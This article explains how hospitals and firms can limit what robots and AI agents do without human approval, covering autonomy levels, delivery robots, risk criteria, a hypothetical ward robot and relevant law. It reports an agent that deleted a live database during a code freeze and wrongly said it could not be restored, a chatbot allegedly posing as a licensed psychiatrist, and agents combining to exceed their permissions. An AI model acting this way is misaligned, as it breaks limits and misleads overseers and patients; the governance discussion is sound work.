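# How to limit what robots and AI agents may decide without human approval in clinical and business work

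## What it means to let a robot decide

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or a robot body, unlike an advisory system, which only gives answers. In a hospital, an agent might order dressings, move an appointment or send a message to a patient. A service robot does useful tasks for people outside factory production, such as carrying blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. Hospitals, pharmacies and shops now use both, and they need to decide which kinds of action a person must approve first.

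An organisation delegates authority to a robot when it permits the robot to carry out a kind of action without a person approving each case. It can delegate some kinds of action and not others. For example, a pharmacy that lets a robot take any locked drawer to any ward has delegated transport, but not choosing the drug, setting the dose or giving the drug to the patient.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

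In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish a system's agency, which is what it can perceive and affect, from its autonomy, which is how far it acts without people. This separates capability from permission, which are easy to confuse because a machine that does something well looks as if it is in charge of it. Their scale of agency runs from a model that only reasons over text it is given, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Their scale of autonomy is based on the person's role. At the lowest level, an operator commands each step. Higher up, an approver signs off the consequential steps, and at the highest level, an observer watches and can step in.

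A system can sit high on one scale and low on the other. A program that scans new legislation and posts briefings to a dashboard may work alone but be unable to alter official records. Another may be able to change those records, but only when an official tells it to. Safin and Balta add that whether an action can be reversed does not depend on who authorised it. For example, a swallowed tablet is just as hard to take back when a nurse has signed for it.

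Permission also depends on when a person checks the action. Prior approval requires a person to approve the specific action before it happens. In retrospective review, a person checks actions afterwards, either all of them or a sample. With no review, people discover a mistake only if they notice its effects. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a screening programme in which staff check a random 10% of negative results. A wrong negative has a 90% chance of not being checked, so the review does little for the individual patient, but it can reveal a rising error rate.

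Staff may want this kind of review even for work they are glad to hand over. A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of a system that coordinates the next steps by itself, but would still want to know what it had done.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these arrangements. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a governance guide, describes agents that send a portal message, file an insurance request or update a medication list while a person nominally supervises but does not approve any of the individual steps. That person is not giving prior approval, whatever the hospital's policy calls the role.

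### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels by who authorises the action. The table lists these levels and illustrates them with an example that is not from the paper, in which a blood test shows that a patient's potassium is low.

| Level | Name | What happens after the low result |
|---|---|---|
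| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the result beside the normal range. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends a replacement dose, and a doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the whole order, which goes out only if a doctor approves it for this patient. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system places the order itself, provided the case falls within limits the hospital set beforehand. |
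| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages the patient's potassium over several days, changing doses and tests as results arrive. |

At A1 the output is advice, while at A2 it is something a computer can execute. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. But the decisive step is from A2 to A3, which they call the delegation boundary. Up to A2, a person looking at the individual patient can stop a wrong order before it is carried out. From A3 on, people set the limits in advance and see the individual case afterwards or never. This may be the smallest technical change on the ladder, since it can be made by switching off a confirmation screen while the model, the data and the order stay the same.

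Other papers draw the line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its critical transition at the move from advisory support to delegated execution, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, treats drafting a set of orders and placing them as different degrees of agency. This agreement among people who write frameworks is not evidence that hospitals using the levels harm fewer patients, and Liu and Liu say their worked cases do not establish that delegated action is safe. Nobody yet knows whether two hospitals would put the same system at the same level.

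Scales of this kind come from older engineering ones. A 1994 standard for robot vocabulary introduced a "degree of autonomy", and surgical robotics later borrowed a scale from autonomous vehicles that runs from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), as *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* recounts. Reviewers tend to grade a whole machine this way, but Liu and Liu grade one action within one task, so the same robot can have A3 authority for one task and A1 for another.

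They also treat the higher levels as optional. A hospital may keep an action at A1 or A2 permanently, and that does not mean the project has stalled.

### What deployed robots may do alone

Most service robots now working in hospitals are used for deliveries. The best documented is Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, had put it into more than 25 US hospitals by August 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), and Children's Hospital Los Angeles alone counted over 40,000 deliveries. On *Care is a team effort*, a page for hospital customers, the company markets Moxi for "non-patient-facing tasks" such as carrying supplies, delivering lab samples and medicines, and fetching items from central stores.

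The new version, Moxi 2.0, does act more independently than the old one. The company says it resolves more unusual situations without help and keeps its safety and navigation functions on board, so that it can finish a delivery when the Wi-Fi fails. All of this extra independence concerns getting through a corridor. (Makers may also keep remote staff on call for robots that get stuck, so a robot without an escort is not always a robot without a helper.)

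Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) describes how staff and Relay, a rival courier robot, divide the work. An authorised member of staff swipes a badge, loads a lockable bin and tells the robot where to go. The robot then calls lifts, opens badge-controlled doors and steers through hallway traffic on its own. Relay Robotics, the maker, reports that 99.8% of deliveries succeeded in a 2025 pilot at about 50 a day, or roughly one failure every ten days. The statement does not break the failures down, so a late blanket would count the same as a lost specimen.

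In two studies of delivery robots, people load the robot and choose where it goes. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a Chinese hospital where staff place finished infusions in the robot's boxes and pick the destination on its screen, and the robot follows preprogrammed routes. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, participants played nurses and care recipients. The "nurse" chose the room, typed the list of items, loaded the tray and started the trip, and the recipient then confirmed the handover by voice or touchscreen. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a review, reports a Mayo Clinic pilot in which a robot carried specimens between two areas and completed every task without a human escort. The review also warns that published evidence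 on such robots is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors' own case studies.

Hospital robots have less authority the closer they get to patients. On 30 September 2026, NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty hospital beds, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. In Milan, a 1.2-metre robot called Alter-Ego can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide them to treatment or stand in for a doctor who is working remotely, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). In June a human operator was still controlling it remotely, and autonomous operation was planned from July. A neurologist there said nobody had considered letting it give out pills, according to InternetUA's *В італійській лікарні тестують 1,2-метрового робота для допомоги пацієнтам* (2026).

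*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised pilot trial, with 229 surgical patients, of a robot that talks to patients. The robot offered education, support and basic triage. Clinical staff wrote its scripts and supervised escalation, which means handing a case to a person when a rule or the machine's uncertainty requires it. The trial was feasible, but the robot did little to improve patients' engagement or their view of the care.

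Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles runs three Moxi robots. Its chief nursing executive, David Marshall, described the limit in CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*: "Robots touch things and people touch people."

Surgical robots do touch people, and the word "robot" is most misleading when applied to them. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale. It placed 86% at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% at level 3, where the robot carries out a task under the surgeon's supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports both figures.

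Some machines do alter tissue by themselves, including eye lasers, bone-milling robots and radiosurgery machines. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4 of the surgical scale. But a clinician has already set or approved the plan for each patient, so by Liu and Liu's test this looks like A2, human-confirmed execution. The machine has almost no delegated authority, even though it does nearly all of the physical work.

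### Where the clinical authority sits

None of the delivery and ward robots described above selects a drug, sets a dose or makes a diagnosis, though news coverage can suggest that hospital robots already make medical decisions. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that most clinical robots work in narrow settings, rely on fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician. Makers' documents are limited as evidence because they describe intended use, not what happens on a short-staffed night shift. Still, a company whose robot had clinical authority would have a strong commercial reason to advertise it.

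The clearest case of a machine with such authority is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Digital Diagnostics' *The FDA just opened the door to let AI make medical decisions* recounts that in 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Juli Goldstein, speaking for the product, told AdvaMed (2026), the medical-device trade association, that in the main trial it avoided 91% of unnecessary specialist visits by giving a negative result on the spot. No specialist looks at a photograph that the software has passed, which is the source of both the saving and the risk.

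Five years after that authorisation, the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) found no system in healthcare that acted autonomously and made informed decisions in complex environments. This finding is consistent with the authorisation only because reading one kind of photograph for one disease is a narrow task. Utah's AI prescribing pilots have since given software a broader task.

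Even in software, delegation remains the exception. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as purely supportive: the clinician makes the decision, whether they see the AI's output from the start or after forming a first opinion. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (June 2026) still finds substantial human supervision wherever agentic clinical AI is in use. Machines hold little clinical authority so far, and most of it lies with software that doesn't control a robot. The limit is partly a lack of integration, since a hospital could connect prescribing software to a delivery robot with existing technology.

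### A hypothetical ward robot

Consider a hypothetical robot that combines the two. It has a wheeled base, locked drawers, a pair of padded arms, a screen and a voice, along with accounts in the hospital's stock and transport systems. No hospital runs it. Its ten actions are:

1. carrying a locked drawer of medicines from the pharmacy to the ward;
2. handing a patient a dose that a nurse has prepared;
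3. answering a patient's question about visiting hours or meals;
4. answering a patient's question about a medicine or a symptom;
5. entering a patient's reported pain score in the record;
6. steadying a patient while a nurse turns them in bed;
7. repositioning a patient with no nurse present;
8. reordering gloves and dressings from the usual supplier;
9. buying a substitute from a new supplier when the usual one has run out;
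10. booking, changing or cancelling a patient's transport home.

The list mixes clinical, physical and commercial work because a real ward does too. The hypothetical robot can do all ten tasks, but whether it may do each one without human approval is a separate decision. Some tasks will need more than one decision, because turning a patient who broke a hip last week is a different action from turning one who is in for tests.

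### The price of asking

A cautious hospital could require prior approval for everything its robot does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot proposes 400 actions a day and that a nurse needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checks take 200 minutes a day. Suppose also that two of the 400 proposals are wrong and that the nurse catches three-quarters of the wrong ones. Stopping each error then takes more than two hours of the nurse's time, and one error still gets through every other day. If the hospital drops the approvals, it saves the 200 minutes, but both errors get through every day.

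Human checks can also cause harm. Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects human oversight to make results worse as clinical AI becomes more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). In the invented ward, for example, if the nurse mistakenly rejects 1% of the 398 correct proposals, the check blocks about four good actions a day while it stops one and a half bad ones. If the robot were ten times more accurate, the nurse would still block about four good actions a day but would stop a bad one only about once a week.

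That argument treats all mistakes as equal, but on a ward some do much more harm than others. If a nurse wrongly rejects an order for gloves, someone has to place it again, but if the nurse wrongly approves an opioid meant for another patient, the person who receives it may stop breathing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore recommends human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, rather than a nominal final check on everything. A hospital that follows this advice has to know which of its robot's actions are in those categories.

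## Sorting the robot's actions by what a mistake would do

The hospital starts by listing everything its robot can cause to happen. The hypothetical ward robot's ten tasks may not cover everything, because a user account often allows more than the job requires. The account that reorders gloves may also be able to change a delivery address or add a supplier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft on how banks could document what their agents may do. It proposes checking an agent's stated limits against its access rights and the tool calls it actually makes. If the agent's credentials permit a kind of action that the bank's document excludes, the document is wrong, even if the agent has never taken that action.

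Software teams tend to organise such a list by tool, which is more useful for auditing than for deciding permissions. A testing framework from CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, has separate columns for calls to predefined functions, clicking and typing on a screen, and writing and running new code. Predefined calls are easy to log, and new code is the hardest to audit. But different tools can have the same effect. The ward robot could cancel a patient's transport through a function call or by clicking a button in the booking system, and the patient would be stuck in the lobby either way. One tool can also have very different effects, since the function that sends a patient the lunch menu could also send advice to stop taking a blood thinner.

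UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, sorts an agent's actions into five tiers by their impact, not by how hard they are to implement. In the first two, the agent may observe or make reversible changes in its own workspace without asking. In the third, it notifies someone when it makes a reversible change to something other people share. In the fourth, a person approves the exact content of anything consequential that leaves the system, such as an email or a grade. In the fifth, destructive actions such as deleting data need approval from two people or an emergency procedure.

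### Five criteria

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out a more detailed test with five criteria. The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, but its criteria apply fairly well to a hospital ward.

The first two are consequence (how severe the harm is if the action is wrong) and reversibility (whether and how fast someone can undo the action). Ghanem ranks reversibility highest because an error that can be undone becomes an expense. For example, if the ward robot orders the wrong gloves, the hospital pays to return them.

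Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a nurse needs 30 seconds and the situation allows only five, the nurse can't approve the action in advance. The hospital can then either let the machine act within preset limits or not automate the action.

The fourth criterion is whether an independent check exists, meaning that something other than the acting model can tell when the action is wrong. A simple program that compares the barcodes on a patient's wristband and medicine cup is a good check of the patient's identity. A second AI model is a good check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Ghanem measures this by dividing how often the checker misses the first model's own errors by how often it misses errors that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently.

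Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ward robot gets 1% of its stock orders wrong and that a second model, which checks the orders, misses 5% of errors planted to test it. If the two models failed independently, one order in 2,000 would be wrong and get through. But if the checker misses 20% of the robot's own errors, the figure is one in 500, four times as many. Ghanem cites evidence that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, so buying the checker from another company may not be enough to make the failures independent.

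The last criterion is exposure to adversaries, meaning whether someone hostile can influence the information the robot acts on. For example, a fraudster can send it a convincing offer of cheap gloves. Ghanem also counts an action as exposed if it alters the AI system itself, such as by retraining the model or changing its checks.

Ghanem combines the five into a rule that sets the most authority a machine may have over an action. The machine may act unsupervised if people can undo the action quickly, the harm is low, the independent check is good and exposure is low. If one of these conditions fails, the machine may still act within preset limits, but a person can veto the action and people audit a sample afterwards. If the harm is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review, a person approves each case. If there is no good check and either harm or exposure is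 high, the machine only advises. Some decisions always stay with people, including changing the limits, disabling a safeguard, replacing the model and signing off an incident.

Two hospitals could follow the rule faithfully and still give the same robot different permissions. An action that is hard to undo but passes every other test fits both the description for preset limits and the one for case-by-case approval. Ghanem also lets whoever is accountable for the system set the thresholds for "high" and "low".

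### Twelve classes from banking

Hsu and colleagues propose a finer classification, also organised by reversibility. The table lists their twelve classes, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent for the hypothetical ward robot.

| Class | Example in a bank | Reversibility | Hypothetical ward equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable | Check the glove stock |
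| A2 Analyse | Score or simulate | Not applicable | Estimate when gloves will run out |
| A3 Draft for a person | Draft an email | Full | Draft an order for a nurse to send |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Full | Pass a patient's question to a nurse |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible | Enter a pain score |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly reversible | Mark a delivery as complete |
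| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Answer a patient's question |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly reversible | Book transport that staff can cancel |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Pay a supplier |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | None |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds further risk | Let a new user open the drawers |
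| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Adds further risk | Hand a task to another robot |

A bank using the scheme writes down two sets for each agent, the classes it permits and the classes it prohibits. On this scale alone, an agent that only reads, with nobody watching, is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Many people would expect the opposite, because the assistant has a person in charge of it. (Hsu and colleagues add that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier.)

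The twelve classes come from a scheme for banks, and none covers touching a person or the ward robot's carrying, handing over, steadying and repositioning. Class A7 is too broad for a ward because it covers answers about both visiting hours and chest pain. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends setting approval thresholds for each task according to the clinical consequences of an error. Under its scheme, an agent may monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, while other actions need a clinician's confirmation or go straight to a person.

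### A signature does not make an action reversible

Safin and Balta judge reversibility by what the tool does and how hard the result is to undo in practice. A caseworker can amend a pending note, but reversing a submitted filing requires a formal cancellation or an appeal.

Approval doesn't change whether a mistake can be undone, so a hospital should judge reversibility before it decides who approves what. If it marks actions as low-risk because a nurse signs for them, it hides the ones that need the nurse's attention.

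Redesigning an action can make it easier to undo. The ward robot could hold every transport cancellation for ten minutes before sending it, so that a nurse who notices a mistake can stop the cancellation. Ghanem applies similar reasoning to isolating a live server. The machine may isolate the server within preset limits if staff have tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise, a person approves the isolation first.

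The test matters because an agent can be wrong about what people can undo. UT Austin's slides describe how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze, including records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent reported that the database couldn't be restored, but the restoration worked. Wrongly reporting that an action can be undone would be worse, because staff would rely on a remedy that doesn't exist.

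### Recoverability in physical care

Most physical actions on a patient cannot be undone. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that a robot's error can cause immediate bodily harm, and calls for autonomous tasks that fail safely and allow recovery. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) requires a robot to show first that it can do a task well. How much authority it then gets depends on recoverability, meaning how well people can recover from the failures that could credibly happen. A robot that turned patients correctly 999 times in 1,000 would still have to be assessed on how well people could recover from its failures.

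Recoverability has four parts:

- Detectability: someone or something notices the failure.
- Interruptibility: a person or a safety system can stop the action in time.
- Reversibility or clinical compensability: staff can undo the effect, or treat the patient so that it does no lasting harm.
- Bounded consequences: the harm stays within a known limit even if everything else fails.

Liu and Liu illustrate the approach with a robot that repositions patients. If the robot fails the recovery criteria, the hospital restricts the action, redesigns it or refuses to authorise it. The hypothetical details that follow show how this might work for the ward robot's seventh action, repositioning a patient with no nurse present.

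Suppose the robot turns patients at night to prevent pressure sores. A drip line could catch under the patient and pull out. The force sensors in the robot's arms may not register such a light tug, and a sedated patient won't complain, so nobody may notice until morning. The robot can stop at once, but stopping halfway could leave the patient balanced on one side near the edge of the bed. A nurse can replace a drip line, but if the robot presses on a healing hip and displaces the bone, the patient may need surgery. Capping the arms' force would limit how severe some of these injuries could be, but not injuries from a fall.

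The hospital could restrict the action to patients who are awake and able to speak, have no lines or fractures, and have a nurse in the room. It could redesign the robot to lower a patient safely from any point in the turn, add a sensor for the lines, and repeat the assessment. It would probably refuse to let the robot turn sedated patients.

Liu and Liu also want human control at a point where a person can still change the outcome. In the night-time example, a nurse who approves the turn beforehand can't see the line catch. A nurse watching on video from the far end of the ward might see it, but too late to act. So they assess the whole loop from sensing to movement, since an accurate model is little use if the arm brakes slowly.

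The framework is conceptual, and Liu and Liu say it needs empirical validation. No results yet show that hospitals using it injure fewer patients. Methods for testing such systems are also at an early stage. *EmbodiedGovBench (2026)*, a benchmark for robot agents, measures whether a system follows its rules, stays recoverable and remains open to human override when conditions change. It describes testing these properties together as underdeveloped. For now, a refusal to let the robot turn patients alone rests on reasoning about how it could fail. That refusal is consistent with Georgadarellis et al. (2026), who observed nurses at work and concluded that robots currently suit auxiliary and background roles best.

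### The ward robot's ten actions

The hypothetical hospital gives each action one of four defaults. "Act alone" means the robot acts and logs the action, and staff may look at a sample of the log. "Act and report" means it also tells a named person straight afterwards. These two groups form the robot's delegation envelope, the set of actions it may take on its own. "Ask first" means the robot needs approval before acting, and "never" means it has no authority to take the action. The tenth item takes two rows because Liu and Liu grade single actions within a task rather than whole machines.

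| Action (hypothetical) | What a mistake would do | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry a locked drawer of medicines to the ward | The drawer arrives late or at the wrong ward, still locked | Act and report |
| 2. Hand a patient a dose that a nurse has prepared | The wrong patient swallows it | Ask first |
| 3. Answer a question about visiting hours or meals | A visitor comes at the wrong time | Act alone |
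| 4. Answer a question about a medicine or a symptom | A patient with an emergency waits, and nobody knows | Never; pass it to a nurse |
| 5. Enter a reported pain score | Staff give too much or too little pain relief | Act and report |
| 6. Steady a patient while a nurse turns them | The patient slips or bruises, and the nurse sees it | Ask first |
| 7. Reposition a patient with no nurse present | An injury goes unnoticed for hours | Never |
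| 8. Reorder gloves and dressings from the usual supplier | The storeroom holds too many boxes | Act alone |
| 9. Buy a substitute from a new supplier | The money goes to a fraudster, or faulty goods reach patients | Ask first |
| 10a. Book transport home | Staff cancel a ride that nobody needs | Act and report |
| 10b. Change or cancel transport | The patient has no way home, and someone else has the slot | Ask first |

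The default for the medicine drawer depends on someone noticing that a drawer is missing. A lost drawer does little harm if the ward sends someone to look for it, but the ward will do so only if it knows the drawer should have arrived. The report therefore helps make the action recoverable.

The wristband barcode is a good independent check when the robot hands over a dose, but the action still fails two of Ghanem's conditions for acting unsupervised, because the harm can be serious and nobody can take the dose back. A nurse can also notice that the patient has become too drowsy to swallow safely, which the barcode can't show.

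The main reason for the hospital's "never" on medical questions is that mistakes are hard to detect, because a patient who hears that a symptom can wait has no reason to press the call button. There is also some evidence that language models make this mistake. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a 2026 study in which, in a structured test, a language model rated 52% of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. One test of one model is thin evidence, and newer models may do better. The third action also needs care, because some questions about meals, such as "Does the soup contain nuts?", belong with the medical questions.

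### Where the sorting fails

A table like this classifies each action separately, but a series of acceptable actions can still end in harm. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, give the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. Following a clinician-approved protocol, an agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible. But closing the task may delete the only reminder, nobody may be responsible for the postponed test, and the patient now has a reassuring message based on an old result.

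Similarly, the ward robot could book a patient an earlier ride home, then deliver the patient's locked drawer of discharge medicines on schedule for the original departure. Both actions are correct according to the table, but the patient goes home without the medicines.

A high task completion rate doesn't show that an agent triages patients well. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark, PatientAgentBench, in which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on triage quality. They propose counting the consequential actions an agent has taken since a clinician last reviewed the patient. They would also keep each postponed test open, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone has reviewed the result. Hsu and colleagues describe how agents can together do something none of them has permission to do alone, for example when one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction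 and a third submits it. The inventory therefore needs entries for combinations of actions as well as single actions.

The table can also go wrong when a record is easy to correct but its effect on a patient isn't. Hsu and colleagues class internal notes as reversible, and a nurse can fix a wrong pain score in seconds. But if the robot records a 2 as an 8 and another nurse gives an opioid because of it, correcting the score doesn't remove the drug from the patient's body. The hypothetical hospital could mark each score as unconfirmed until a nurse has asked the patient, and bar anyone from basing a dose on an unconfirmed score.

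Liu and Liu's warfarin paper distinguishes reversibility, which is whether someone can undo an action, from clinical recoverability, which is whether the patient's care can still get back to an acceptable course. Nobody can take back a paracetamol tablet given an hour early, but a nurse can delay the next one. The room for correction depends on the patient's physical reserves, whether staff can respond in time, and whether they have reliable information. Liu and Liu say that strength in one of these should not make up for a dangerous gap in another. A ward with one nurse at 3 a.m. has less room for correction than the same ward at 11 a.m., so the same action may need a stricter default at night. Liu and Liu propose no validated thresholds, and their approach has not yet been tested in a prospective trial.

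Finally, waiting for approval can cause harm. If a patient stops responding while the ward robot is beside the bed, the robot should call the emergency team without asking anyone. Liu and Liu say that a critical deterioration should trigger the usual urgent-care procedure without waiting for routine reauthorisation. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of the team's time. Letting the robot make the call also fits Ghanem's approach to fast decisions, in which an accountable person approves a class of reversible actions in advance. The machine must wait for approval before taking any other action, even when the delay means it can't act in time.

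That last rule is hard to apply to a robot that is already holding someone. If a patient begins to slide off the bed while the robot is steadying them and both of the nurse's hands are occupied, there is no time to ask. Gripping harder could bruise the patient, letting go could break a hip, and freezing could also cause harm. The hospital has to choose the response beforehand, perhaps a slow lowering back onto the mattress, and test it on a weighted dummy. If no response passes the test, the hospital moves the sixth action from "ask first" to "never".

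## Decisions the law reserves to a person

The hypothetical hospital set its own defaults for the ward robot, but in many jurisdictions the law already sets some of them. A hospital may set stricter limits than the law requires, but not looser ones.

Who may decide, who must be able to intervene, and who pays for harm are separate legal questions, though people often confuse them. If the ward robot gives a patient the wrong drug, licensing law determines who was allowed to choose the drug, safety law may require that someone could have stopped the robot, and liability law determines who compensates the patient. A robot that someone can stop still needs legal authority to prescribe, and a doctor's signature doesn't release the robot's maker from paying for a defect.

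### Who may diagnose and prescribe

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a disease without a licence. According to the Medical Board of California (2026), only a licensed "natural person" may practise medicine in the state. Software therefore can't legally practise medicine there, however accurate it is.

Most licensing laws are older than modern AI, but regulators have started applying them to it. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania took action under its decades-old Medical Practice Act against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot platform. Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* recounts that a state investigator described symptoms of depression to a character called Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and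 that it displays disclaimers. No court had ruled on the allegations when Mondaq described the case.

Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) advises companies to judge a tool's legal risk by what it does. Scheduling and general education carry less risk than asking about symptoms, interpreting the answers and giving the patient a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. For the hypothetical ward robot, handling questions about visiting hours would therefore be less risky than handling questions about chest pain. A notice on its screen saying that it isn't a doctor might not change that.

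Utah has temporarily waived some of its licensing rules for pilot programs that test AI prescribing, but a state can't waive the federal law that generally requires an in-person examination before anyone prescribes a controlled drug online.

### Statutes written for AI

Some newer laws reserve particular decisions to a person. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, deny or modify a request to a health insurer on the grounds that the treatment isn't medically necessary. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The decision must also take account of the patient's own records and can't rest solely on data about a group.

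The provision on who may decide mentions denials and modifications but not approvals, so an insurer can probably let software approve a routine scan as long as a clinician decides every refusal. This difference makes sense because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that clinicians had a role in these decisions before the AI provisions existed. SB 1120 makes clear that an insurer can't avoid the rule by automating the decision.

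Illinois has gone further for therapy. Its governor signed a law on AI therapy in August 2025 that took effect immediately, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a statement from IDFPR, the state's professional regulator. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, but approval does not make an AI's therapeutic conversation with a client lawful. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

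The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly. The term includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in emotional distress, if the exchange takes place in a clinical or professional setting and is meant to address a mental health concern. If a therapist in Illinois used the hypothetical ward robot to comfort an anxious client, even a few sentences of reassurance could violate the Act. The therapist could still use AI to book appointments, process bills and keep records.

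Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI mental health chatbots, while Tennessee prohibits them only from presenting AI as a therapist, according to Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026). California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy on 30 September 2026 because it was too broad.

On the same day, the governor signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Without the second prohibition, a hospital could have the ward robot tell an unlicensed assistant which drug to inject, and then say that a human had given the injection. AI may still book and cancel appointments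 where doing so requires no licence.

A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare*. The order doesn't itself repeal any state laws, so hospitals still have to comply with them.

### When decision software is a medical device

US device law determines whether the FDA oversees a product. Some software that helps clinicians make decisions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

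- It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or body sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as laboratory results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

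Software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients is a device. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even though a nurse or doctor responds to it. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from a statute.

In the earlier example of a patient with low potassium, software that reads the laboratory result and lists treatment options for a doctor could fall outside the definition of a device. If the same software chose the dose and placed the order itself, it would replace the doctor's judgement and would probably be a device. A hospital that removes the confirmation step may therefore change the product's legal status.

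The FDA can still allow devices with considerable authority onto the market, such as the retinal screening system. In December 2025 it also cleared UpDoc, an AI agent for managing insulin, as a prescription device, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Clearance lets a company sell the device for its stated use but doesn't give the device a medical licence, so the hospital must also check state law.

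The FDA may eventually pay closer attention to delegation to AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper outlining a way to score generative AI functions partly by how independently they act, from providing information to fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy changes.

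### Human oversight in European law

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category is defined in law and includes certain sensitive uses and some AI in regulated products. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and override it or stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

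Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (Some police and border uses are exempt.)

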